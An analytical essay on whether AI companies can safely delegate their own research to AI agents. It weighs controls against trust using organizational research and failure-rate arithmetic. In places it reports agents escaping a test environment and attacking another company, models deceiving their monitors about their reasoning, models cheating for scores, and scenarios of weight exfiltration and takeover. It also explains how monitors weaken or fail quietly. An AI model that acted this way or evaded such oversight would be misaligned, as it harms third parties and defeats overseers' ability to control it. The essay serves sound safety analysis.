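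In a note on Substack in September, Narayanan put little weight on those limitations, because AI might overcome them soon. He argues instead that people can hand over whatever they understand well enough to specify as a task, but someone still has to do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. A company could therefore delegate every task without automating the whole process. Narayanan welcomes this human bottleneck. He thinks people needn't check every task if the process as a whole gives them enough points at which to oversee it and companies invest enough in human understanding and control.

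### A company that uses its own model at once

Many delays in adoption occur because someone has to turn a model into a product, and then a customer such as a hospital or a bank has to decide whether to buy it. An AI company that gives research work to its own model skips most of this. The staff who trained the model can start using it the same day, they are expert enough to work around its faults, and no outside customer can refuse it. Adoption can then happen faster than learning, which makes this the hardest case for the normal-technology view.

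A defender of gradual adoption can reply that AI companies learn from their errors too, and perhaps faster than anyone else. For example, OpenAI's limited use of its long-task model revealed failures that its tests had missed. Heavy use also reveals rare failures sooner. A failure that happens in 1 task in 10,000 will appear about once in 100 days if a company delegates 100 tasks a day, and about once a day if it delegates 10,000.

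Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that dangerous behaviour appears gradually, which they call the continuity hypothesis. They think this year's incidents support it, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. This is somewhat reassuring, but the public mostly hears about agents that hide badly, so the list of known incidents would look the same if other agents had hidden well.

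Under heavy use, an error also recurs more times before anyone finds it. If staff take two weeks to notice a failure that happens in 1 task in 10,000, the company that delegates 10,000 tasks a day will have had about 14 failures by then, while the slower company will probably have had none.

Some errors may also be too large to learn from. If an experiment is spoiled, the company loses some computing time and can do better next week. But if a model leaves a flaw in its successor's training, staff might not notice until the successor is doing much of the company's research, possibly including the research meant to find such flaws. If the company's agents carried out a serious cyberattack, the company would learn something, but only after other people had been harmed. Gradual adoption doesn't deal well with errors like these unless the company sets limits on them before it has seen any happen.

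In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal-technology framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. In the September note, he says that full recursive self-improvement is where the balance between people and AI could break, and he considers this closed loop a better target for regulation than computing-power thresholds. A company could also reach full recursive self-improvement gradually, by giving its models one more piece of the research process each time the last piece went well.

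## The case that controls cannot justify delegation without aligned models or slower development

A company that hands over its research one piece at a time may eventually depend on safeguards designed by people less capable than the models being restrained. Some researchers think safeguards can't restrain such models, and that a company needs evidence about what its models are trying to do before it delegates more. If it can't get that evidence, they think it should slow down. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many of the schemes used until now would then stop working.

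Several people who hold versions of this view help run the companies that are delegating. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and later headed AI safety at a US government institute, recently joined OpenAI's board. Hardly anyone in this group rejects control altogether. Pachocki, for instance, wants better monitoring, and even the employees who want companies to stop training new models would presumably keep the safeguards on existing ones. But people in this group don't think control can make a capable model so safe that its aims stop mattering, so they reject it as a substitute for aligned models or slower development.

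### Harm that revocation comes too late to prevent

Withdrawing a permission prevents only future harm. If an agent copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a computer outside the company, the copy will keep running even after the company cancels every permission the agent had.

Christiano worries about an extreme case of this. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened his Hinton Lectures in November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue goals of their own and nobody can stop them. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarizes one of his scenarios, in which agents inside an AI company gain control of the company, copy themselves elsewhere and spread through the internet's infrastructure. By then, the company could not stop them by revoking their permissions.

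Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover next year at about 10%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). This is one expert's judgment, and Häggström notes that Christiano stresses how uncertain the timing is.

When harm is irreversible, even a small remaining risk matters a great deal. Suppose, to invent a number, that good controls reduce the chance of an irreversible disaster to 1% a year. The chance of at least one in ten years is then

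1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

A company can fix the cause of an ordinary failure, so the second year is safer than the first, but it may not get that chance after a disaster of this kind.

This argument counts mainly against audits and revocation, which come after an agent has acted. Isolation and advance approval come before the agent acts, and a company can require them for any action it can't undo. But they have to work every time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment before their July attack on another AI company, Hugging Face.

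### Safeguards that weaken as models improve

A control evaluation shows how well particular safeguards contain a particular model. When the company trains a more capable model, the old result is a poor guide to the new risk, because the new model may be able to get past the same safeguards.

Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) describes chain-of-thought monitoring, which has been OpenAI's main method for checking alignment. Monitoring examines the reasoning a model writes out as it works, in order to learn why the model acts as well as what it does. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing", partly because newer models can do much more without writing their reasoning down. He expects doubts about monitoring to hold back AI progress more and more.

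Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but better behaviour in newer models may not make up for weaker monitoring. Suppose an old model attempts something harmful 1,000 times a year and monitoring catches 99% of the attempts, so 10 succeed. A new model makes only 500 attempts, but monitoring catches 90% of them, so 50 succeed, five times as many as with the old model.

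Safeguards can improve too. Pachocki hopes to make models' reasoning easier to monitor and to add monitors that examine activity inside the network. A company can also repeat its control evaluation for each new model and keep delegation narrow if the safeguards fail. Anthropic was more confident than Pachocki in August, when it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That position is reasonable as long as safeguards and tests keep up with the models. If they fall behind, the company has to slow down or accept more risk.

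### Overseers with the same faults

People can't read everything that thousands of agents produce, so companies use AI to oversee AI. If the overseer and the model it oversees learned from similar data in similar ways, they may have similar faults.

A fault can also pass from one model to another in training. Pachocki mentions that when a company rewards a model for aligned behaviour, an AI usually does the evaluating. Suppose the evaluator doesn't notice when a summary of experiments leaves out the runs that crashed. It will give such summaries high marks, which teaches the new model to write more of them. If the company then uses the same evaluator to monitor the new model at work, the monitor will approve a habit it helped to create. It is unclear how often this happens, so this argument is more speculative than the one about weakening safeguards.

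A company could choose an overseer that is less like the model it oversees. An older model might not share the new model's faults, but it is usually weaker and so may miss problems. A rival company's newest model would be different and capable, but to use it, the company would have to expose its most secret research to a rival's product.

Shared faults would do the most damage in alignment research. In the introduction to his interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) writes that Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves. Pachocki also wants automated research to produce new alignment methods. Companies would then be asking models how to make models trustworthy, and an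 error shared by the researchers and their AI reviewers could end up in every later model.

### Controls that fail quietly

If a monitoring system crashes and all work stops, staff know they have lost it. But if it keeps running and no longer detects the behaviour it is meant to catch, staff may take the lack of alerts as a good sign and give the agent more access. They would be safer knowing they had no monitor. Mills's anonymous sources describe advanced internal models that sometimes give monitors a deceptive account of their reasoning. Mills gives no figure for how often this happens, but a monitor misled by such an account would fail without alerting staff.

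Some more invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model will try to cause serious harm in its first month, and a monitor that works has a 90% chance of catching it. After a month with no alarm, the chance that the model tried is about 0.5%. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that the monitor has quietly stopped working. If the model did try, the chance of hearing no alarm is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28, so after a silent month the chance that it tried is

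(0.05 × 0.28) ÷ (0.05 × 0.28 + 0.95) ≈ 1.5%

A company that assumes its monitor works underestimates the risk by a factor of almost three. It can reduce this error by regularly staging problems and checking whether the monitor raises an alarm.

The same numbers also support using imperfect controls. Even the monitor whose reliability was in doubt reduced the estimate from 5% to 1.5%, and an alarm would have given the company a reason to stop. Controls like this can give the company more time for alignment research, provided it uses the time that way.

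### Evidence about a model's aims

If controls aren't enough, a company needs grounds to trust the model itself. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment (whether a model tries to do what someone asked) from value alignment (whether it keeps to good principles when its instructions conflict or the situation is new). Wide delegation depends on value alignment, since nobody can write instructions for everything that may come up in a week of research. Pachocki wants models to hold human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them.

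Companies have two main ways to train for this, and he finds a weakness in each. One is to reward a model for following written principles, which works well on average but can fail in situations the training didn't cover. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the agents respected a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits. The other way is to train the model on data that encourages good behaviour. A model that starts out this way can still learn to bend its principles if later training pushes it hard enough towards difficult goals. Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said companies have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Fortune, 2026).

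Tests of alignment are uncertain for the same reason. A model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere, and Pachocki writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory to predict when. He therefore thinks checking whether alignment methods work is arguably more important than the methods themselves. But OpenAI does much of this checking with chain-of-thought monitoring, the tool he says is becoming less reliable. So a company can't simply rely on alignment when its controls weaken, because it uses some of the same tools to check whether a model is aligned.

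### Who should slow down, and until when

Pachocki wants companies to direct automated research towards alignment and monitoring, and to slow down when their confidence in safety falls behind. He believes no company has solved these problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

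He also writes that the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that they are needed to defend against other AI. Kahn calls this reasoning circular. The argument is at least hard to reconcile with a slowdown. Kahn also reports that OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The conflict would be smaller if existing models could do most of the defensive work, and Pachocki sees a narrow window in which the best available models could make critical systems more secure.

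Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, wants companies to stop improving their algorithms now and wait until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a dangerous system, and the company that built it could no longer risk slowing down, even if it saw its models going wrong. Pachocki's slowdown depends instead on alignment and monitoring.

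Some employees in Mills's report think the control problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models. Some fear that executives will put profit before safety. People have also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only, which might protect the public from misuse but wouldn't reduce delegation inside the company. For example, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, yet used it "heavily" for coding and other work.

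Anthropic acknowledged this in its response to Mills. A spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed training one recent model to improve security. An OpenAI spokesperson gave a narrower answer, saying that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases, but OpenAI had also paused some training in September.

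### A shared limit on capability

A company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman therefore propose that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To go beyond each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

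Controls would still matter a great deal under this plan, but Altman and Brockman don't think either controls or alignment would be enough at every level of capability. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The plan lacks some essential details. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

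They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the piece of text that actually comes next, over *N* pieces, then

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ, and perplexity = *e*^loss

A model that always gave the right piece a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower scores are better. Pachocki had proposed the measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Stanciuc reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. These scores are probably losses, since perplexity can't be lower than 1.

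Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One is that companies measure loss before reinforcement learning, so such a limit would push them to get more out of that later stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning. Mills links this kind of training to models that cheat for higher scores, so the limit could encourage a method that makes models harder to trust.

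The limit might still slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

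In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the limit as an incomplete first step. They worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods and use them all at once when the limit was relaxed. They also show how a company could cheat. A very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, so it would count as weak. That trick would be obvious, but auditors would have to read the company's training algorithms and data to catch subtler ones. People who want a slowdown because they doubt the controls on models would therefore need reliable ways to audit companies.

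## Whether control replaces trust or depends on it: research on organizations

An audit is a control, but it reassures only people who trust the auditor. Management researchers have studied this dependence of control on trust for decades, mostly in relationships between companies. A firm that hires a supplier can write a detailed contract and inspect the supplier's work, or it can rely on the supplier's good faith. Researchers disagree about whether the contract replaces good faith or needs it to work.

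### Substitutes or complements

Das and Teng (1998) argue in *Between trust and control* that the confidence a firm needs in its partner before entering an alliance has two distinct sources, trust and control, which add to each other. For example, a drug company might share unpublished results with a smaller firm because the firm has behaved well for ten years, or because a contract lets the company inspect the firm's records. If the company has dealt with the firm for only two years, it can ask for more inspections to compensate.

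Das and Teng also say that controls affect how much partners trust each other, and that trust affects how well the controls work, so controls may not simply replace trust. The drug company's inspections may annoy the smaller firm, or reveal little unless the firm helps.

Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema (2007), in *Trust and Control Interrelations*, summarize both sides of the debate over whether trust and formal control replace each other, and conclude that there is no consistent evidence that they do. According to the substitution thesis, low trust requires a lot of formal control and high trust requires little. Much of the argument is about cost, since people who trust each other can spend less on monitoring. In line with this thesis, Costa had found in an earlier study that members of work teams who trusted each other monitored each other less.

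Costa's result suggests only that people who already trust each other can do without some control. A company with a new model instead wants to use control in place of trust. That is harder, because checking doesn't provide everything that trust does. For example, colleagues who check each other's work may still not warn each other about a problem nobody had thought to check for.

According to the complement thesis, trust and control make each other work better. Clear rules and measures create a track record that people can base their trust on. Managers are also more willing to delegate to staff they can monitor. Trust also makes controls work better, because people resist controls less when they trust those in charge. Without that trust, they question the motives and competence of whoever is checking them.

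The kind of control may matter too. In later work, Das and Teng suggested that strict formal rules can undermine trust by taking away people's freedom to decide what works best, while shared goals and norms can build it. Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema report that a study of Turkish pharmacies and their drug suppliers found support for both ideas.

### A model of the disagreement

Puranam and Vanneste (2009), in *Trust and Governance*, use a small mathematical model to show how researchers can reach opposite conclusions from similar assumptions. A manager is about to make a deal with another firm. She chooses *C*, the complexity of the formal governance, which could be the amount of detail in the contract. The trust between the firms is *t* before the deal and *T* once the governance is in place. The benefit of governance and trust is

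*B* = *f*(*C*) + *g*(*T*) + *β* × *f*(*C*) × *g*(*T*)

Here *f* is what governance contributes by itself and *g* is what trust contributes by itself. Both increase, but *g* rises more slowly as trust grows, so a little more trust helps most when there is none. If *β* is above zero, trust and governance are complements, meaning that more of one makes an extra unit of the other more valuable. Governance also has a cost, *h*(*C*), which rises with its complexity.

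Firms that trust each other more before a deal also trust each other more afterwards, but governance can reduce this trust in two ways. In *direct crowding out*, a partner takes the demand for a long contract as a sign of distrust and becomes less trusting. In *indirect crowding out*, people credit a partner's good behaviour to the contract, so their earlier trust carries over less into the relationship or grows less there.

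Puranam and Vanneste then compare two ways to choose *C*. A manager who *matches* decides how much benefit, *H*, the deal needs and chooses the simplest governance that provides it. A manager who *maximizes* adds governance until the cost of adding a little more would exceed the benefit.

As an example, let *f*(*C*) = *C*, *g*(*T*) = 2√*T*, *h*(*C*) = *C*²/20 and *H* = 10, and suppose there is no crowding out, so that *T* = *t*. The table shows how much governance the manager chooses.

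| How the manager chooses | Interaction | *C* when *t* = 4 | *C* when *t* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | None (*β* = 0) | 6 | 4 |
| Matching | Complements (*β* = 0.1) | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Maximizing | None (*β* = 0) | 10 | 10 |
| Maximizing | Complements (*β* = 0.1) | 14 | 16 |

The matching manager uses less control when she has more trust, even if the two are complements. The maximizing manager considers trust only if it interacts with control, and if they are complements, she uses more control when she has more trust. Someone who observed only that trusting firms write shorter contracts might conclude that trust and contracts are substitutes, when the managers were actually matching.

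Crowding out can reverse these results. A matching manager will increase control as trust rises only if direct crowding out is so strong that extra control destroys more benefit than it adds. In the basic model, a maximizing manager will reduce control as trust rises only if indirect crowding out is strong compared with direct crowding out. In that case, the more trust there was to carry over, the more she loses by adding control. She may also reduce control if *β* is below zero, which means that control and trust make each other less useful.

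The case for formal controls in AI companies is usually a matching argument. The company decides how safe a task has to be, has little trust in its new model, and makes up the difference with controls. In the example without interaction, a company with no trust needs *C* = 10 instead of 6 or 4, which is expensive but possible.

However, the argument assumes that control can always fill the gap. Suppose *f* levels off at 8 because further rules and monitoring catch nothing new. A company that needs 10 can't get there without some trust, however much it spends on control. The company may never reach that limit on a task such as fixing code that has good automated tests, but it might reach it early in open-ended research.

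Puranam and Vanneste also expect trust and contracts to complement each other more strongly where people can't specify everything in advance. Every contract clause leaves gaps, which a partner acting in good faith will fill sensibly. Rules for AI agents have gaps too. If an agent may "change only what the experiment needs", the agent itself often has to judge what the experiment needs.

### Evidence from contracts

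In *Do formal contracts and relational governance function as substitutes or complements?* (2002), Poppo and Zenger tested whether contracts and trust complement each other, using data on firms that bought information services. Managers with more customized contracts also relied more on relational governance, meaning trust and shared expectations, and this combination helped improve the results of the exchange. Many early studies had assumed that contracts and trust were alternatives.

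*Revisiting the interplay between contractual and relational governance* (Cao and Lumineau, 2015) provides the largest body of evidence, combining 149 studies of 33,051 relationships between organizations. Relationships that relied more on contracts also tended to have more trust and stronger relational norms, the unwritten expectations that partners share. Contracts, trust and norms together were associated with more satisfaction, better performance and less opportunism (taking unfair advantage of a partner). Cao and Lumineau regard these results as strong evidence that contracts complement trust and norms.

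The positive correlation is a problem for the simplest substitution thesis, which predicts that firms with more elaborate contracts trust each other less. The correlation is more striking because firms that neither trust nor control each other rarely make a deal, and their absence from the sample would by itself tend to make the correlation negative.

But the correlation doesn't show that contracts create trust. A firm may give a trusted partner a bigger project, which needs a longer contract. And in Puranam and Vanneste's model, a maximizing manager may combine high trust with more control either because the two are complements or because of direct crowding out. The joint effect on performance is better evidence that trust and control are complements, though well-managed firms might be good at contracts, relationships and everything else.

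Some evidence suggests that contracts and relationships can also substitute for each other. Rai, Keil and colleagues (2012), in *Hybrid Relational-Contractual Governance for Business Process Outsourcing*, studied 335 cases of business process outsourcing. Contracts and relationships both helped explain client satisfaction, but relationships mattered more, and elements of the two acted as substitutes. Cao and Lumineau found that the connection between contracts and relationships depends on the institutional environment, the type and length of the relationship, and how researchers measure contracts. Huber, Fischer and colleagues (2013), in *A Process Model of Complementarity and Substitution of Contractual and Relational Governance*, studied information systems outsourcing and found that the connection can also change within a single relationship.

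The results may be mixed partly because contracts are used for both control and coordination, which Lumineau (2017) distinguishes. A clause that fines a supplier for late delivery is a form of control, while a clause that names the engineer to call about a fault helps both firms do the work. Permission tiers can also serve both purposes. A researcher might resent a tier that keeps an agent out of shared code but welcome knowing which agents may change her experiment that night.

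By 2023, several researchers wanted to move on from the debate over whether trust and control are complements or substitutes. In *Rethinking Control and Trust Dynamics in and between Organizations*, Lumineau, Long and colleagues (2023) argue that this question leaves out a lot, because combining trust and control can have good and bad effects at the same time. They organize the field around six themes: what trust and control are, how they interact, who is involved, how they change over time, what results they have, and the context.

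One of their cases is Magnum Photos, a cooperative owned by its photographers, who worry that others will misuse their pictures. Magnum defines members' copyrights clearly and limits members' autonomy, but it also screens new members carefully for shared values. These controls help members to trust the cooperative, which has lasted for more than 75 years. However, Magnum is a poor example of controls replacing slowly earned trust, because it applies its strict rules to people it has already chosen with great care.

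### The hidden costs of control

The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested what happens when one person decides to control another, which correlations between companies can't show. Their laboratory experiment, reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), put participants in pairs. One participant, the agent, had 120 points and could give some to the other, the principal, who had none. The experimenters doubled whatever the agent gave, so a gift of 20 points gave the principal 40. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the choice free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the experiment.

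Agents gave less on average when the principal imposed a minimum than when the principal did not. Selfish agents would give only the minimum if there was one and nothing otherwise, so a principal who expects selfishness should always impose a minimum.

| Minimum available | Average gift without it | Average gift with it | Principals who imposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 26% |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 29% |
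| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 48% |

The minimum prevented agents from giving less than the set amount, but many who would have given much more reduced their gifts. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. The loss was largest when the minimum was lowest, because a minimum of 5 points offended people and secured little in return. A minimum of 20 secured enough to offset most of the lost goodwill.

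Later experiments suggest that the effect is real but often smaller. In *Hidden costs of control* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner reported four replications of the versions with minimums of 5 and 10. These mostly confirmed that control had hidden costs, but the costs were usually too small to cancel the benefit of the minimum. Another experiment divided participants into two groups. Control again reduced some transfers, and agents gave more to principals from their own group.

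The experiment is also much simpler than a job. Participants don't know each other, and the principal's only reason to set a minimum is to get more points. An employee may accept a spending limit because everyone has one. This fits Puranam and Vanneste's expectation that a demand for a contract will do the most damage where people usually manage without one.

The hidden harm from control depends on how much goodwill there was to lose. If every agent had intended to give nothing, a minimum of 10 would have been pure gain. A company that uses controls because it has no reason to count on its model's goodwill is in roughly this position with its model, but not with its staff.

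### What carries over to AI companies

Direct crowding out depends on the controlled party's reaction, and nobody knows whether an AI model has anything like resentment, so a company probably shouldn't base its plans on the idea that monitoring will cause it. Still, a restriction can change what a model does without any resentment. If an agent can't use the data it needs, it may write a worse report or look for another way to get the data. Research on human partners offers little evidence about which it will do.

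Indirect crowding out carries over to AI more easily because it depends on how people judge the agent. When a supplier or a piece of software behaves well under close monitoring, staff can't easily tell how much of that behavior is due to the monitoring. So controls that let a company delegate to a model before trusting it may also delay when the company can trust it.

The direct effect is more likely to appear among the researchers who use the model. Suppose an agent can finish a code change in ten minutes, but the researcher has to wait three hours for approval. She asks for an exemption and gets one, because her project is urgent and she has never caused trouble. Two other teams hear about it and ask for the same. Six months later, half of the company's agents work under exemptions from the official permission tiers.

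None of these researchers wants to cause harm, and each exemption may be reasonable. But the company designed its controls for the whole system, and each exemption replaces some of them with trust in a researcher's judgment about when a model needs checking, often without the company deciding to make that change.

Employees can also react to controls without telling anyone. Lumineau and colleagues describe a study of an organization that introduced new technology which unintentionally let people monitor one another. Some employees hid how they used it, others resisted it together, and suspicion could grow into distrust. In an AI company, staff might keep an agent's failed runs out of shared logs because they don't want a safety team to ask about them. The people running the controls would then know less than before.

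This isn't inevitable. Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema cite earlier research in which employees had more trust in managers who monitored their work. They also describe an argument that people will adopt the values behind a control if it supports their autonomy, competence and relationships with others. A researcher would probably prefer a log that helps her find out why her agent's experiment failed to one she hears about only when she is in trouble.

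So a company can reduce the hidden costs, but only with its staff's cooperation. Even in the simplest case, where the model does not react to control, the controls depend on some trust between people.

### Where the trust goes

Formal controls also depend on the people who run them. Lumineau and colleagues point out that accounting controls rely on trust in those who supply the information, in the people or algorithms that process it, and in decisions about how to report it. A company that audits a branch office because it doesn't trust the branch manager has to trust the auditor and the clerk who supplied the figures.

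People at an AI company decide which tasks belong in which permission tier, build the monitors and choose what counts as suspicious. When a monitor raises an alert, an employee has to decide whether to stop an expensive training run. If these people are careless, too busy or afraid of annoying a senior researcher, the controls will be weaker than they look.

If a monitor detects 90% of harmful actions and staff respond properly to 80% of its alerts, together they stop 72%. If the company has also put 5% of dangerous tasks in a tier with no monitoring, the figure falls to about 68%. These numbers are invented and assume that the failures are unrelated, but they show why a monitor's quality alone is a poor guide to how many harmful actions are stopped. Raising the response rate to 95% would help more than making the monitor perfect.

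Control therefore reduces the need for trust but also shifts some of it to other people. Nadella wants a system that lets a company trust the model as little as possible, but a company using such a system has to trust its security staff a great deal. If one model monitors another, the company also has to trust the people who judged the monitor safe for that job.

Moving trust in this way can still be a large improvement. A model may be in use for only a few months, but the team that controls it can stay for years. The company can learn whether its staff answer alerts promptly, admit mistakes and refuse bad requests for exemptions, and this knowledge is still useful when the model is replaced. The staff also have careers to lose and narrower jobs than a research agent, so earning trust slowly works reasonably well for them.

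It also makes some errors more serious, because a team that puts a class of tasks in the wrong tier affects every agent that does them, whereas a researcher who misjudges one agent may spoil only one project. Outsiders may have no reason to trust the company's staff as the company does, so some of them want independent checks.

### What is left of the substitution claim

When a task's possible loss is limited and staff can check the result, controls can replace much of the trust a company would otherwise need in a particular new model, provided it already has good reason to trust the people who run the controls. A company without such a team can't create one in the week it finishes training a model. The stronger claim, that enough formal control removes the need for slowly earned trust, doesn't fit this research well, because contracts and trust usually occur together and controls are less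 effective when the people around them don't cooperate.

This is partly an inference from suppliers, alliances and laboratory games, but an AI company could test it directly. It could randomly assign research tasks to a model with a long internal record or a new model of similar ability, under light or strict controls. The tasks would have to be ones where the worst possible loss is small, so that light controls are acceptable. If strict controls can replace a long record, they should remove most of the difference in harm between the two models. If controls need trust in the model to work well, they should help less with the new model.

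The company could also apply the strict controls in two ways and assign teams to each at random. Half of the teams would get an explanation of each rule and an answer within an hour to any exemption request. The other half would get the same rules with the usual explanations and delays. The company would then compare how many exemptions each group requested, how often it avoided the controls, and how much useful research it finished.

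Real harm would be too rare to measure, so a separate team would have to plant harmless faults in the agents' work and count how many the controls stopped. With 100 planted faults in each of two groups, a difference between stopping 80% and stopping 90% is only about twice the standard error, and comparing the effect of strict controls across two models needs several times as many faults. A company that delegates thousands of tasks a day could plant that many in a few weeks. The experiment would still reveal little about a model that was deliberately trying to cause harm, because such a model might behave differently when watched, which planted faults don't reproduce.

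## How much a clean record under supervision proves

Staged delegation needs a rule for when to give an agent more freedom, and the usual rule is to require a good record. A company has a model do several thousand tasks under close checking, finds no serious failure, and begins to check less. Hospitals do much the same when they let a trainee work under less direct supervision. Simple arithmetic shows that such a record proves less about ordinary mistakes than most people would guess.

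### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has the same small chance *p* of failing at every task, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA use this model for software such as flight controls. The chance that the agent completes *n* tasks without failing is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

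The company doesn't know *p*. It has seen *n* clean tasks and wants to know how large *p* could still be. The usual method is to find the value of *p* at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes *n* tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. So 3,000 clean tasks support a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, and supporting a rate below 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

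The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but a clean record can't establish that. For example, an agent that fails on average once in 20,000 tasks has an 86% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, so its record will usually look the same as that of an agent that never fails. A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the company then needs over 50% more tasks to support the same bound.

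### A model that lasts two months

Suppose a model does 20,000 checked tasks a month and is due for replacement after two months. If all 40,000 tasks are clean, they support an upper bound of about 1 in 13,000 on its failure rate. At that rate, the model would fail about three times every two months. Its successor would start with no record, unless the company has some reason to think the old one transfers.

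Whether 1 in 13,000 is good enough depends on what a failure costs. In the earlier example, each task was worth $200 to the company. The table shows how long a clean record must be before the company can be reasonably confident that such a task is worth delegating.

| Loss from one failure | Break-even failure rate | Clean tasks needed | Time at 20,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1 in 250 | 750 | About a day |
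| $1 million | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | About three weeks |
| $50 million | 1 in 250,000 | 750,000 | About three years |
| $1 billion | 1 in 5 million | 15 million | About 62 years |

In two months, the model can build a record that justifies giving it tasks with a possible loss of up to about $2.7 million. The company will replace the model before its record is long enough to justify tasks with larger possible losses. If a control caps the loss at $50,000, the model needs a record of only one day's work. Formal controls can therefore shorten the record a model needs, but they don't remove the need for one.

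### What engineers learned from aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before AI companies did. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

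Nobody can test directly for an extremely low failure rate. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers running one copy could expect to wait more than a million years for a failure, and with 10,000 copies running at once, they could still expect to wait 114 years for the first one.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what an observer with no earlier opinion should believe after a period without failures. They conclude that there is an even chance of a failure within another period of the same length. Two clean months would therefore give the invented model even odds of two more. An observer can be more confident only with good reasons that predate the test. In one of their examples, an observer who wants an even chance that the software will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for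 only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing begins.

Finding and fixing failures also helps less as software improves. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the average time the software could then run between failures, and by the 130th it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent trouble appear first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. This is a problem for people who expect companies to learn a model's limits by using it, because companies will discover the rarest failures last, and those may include the worst.

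A software repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to how much worse it could make the software. The only way they know to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards. An AI company that retrains a model to remove an unwanted behavior has the same problem.

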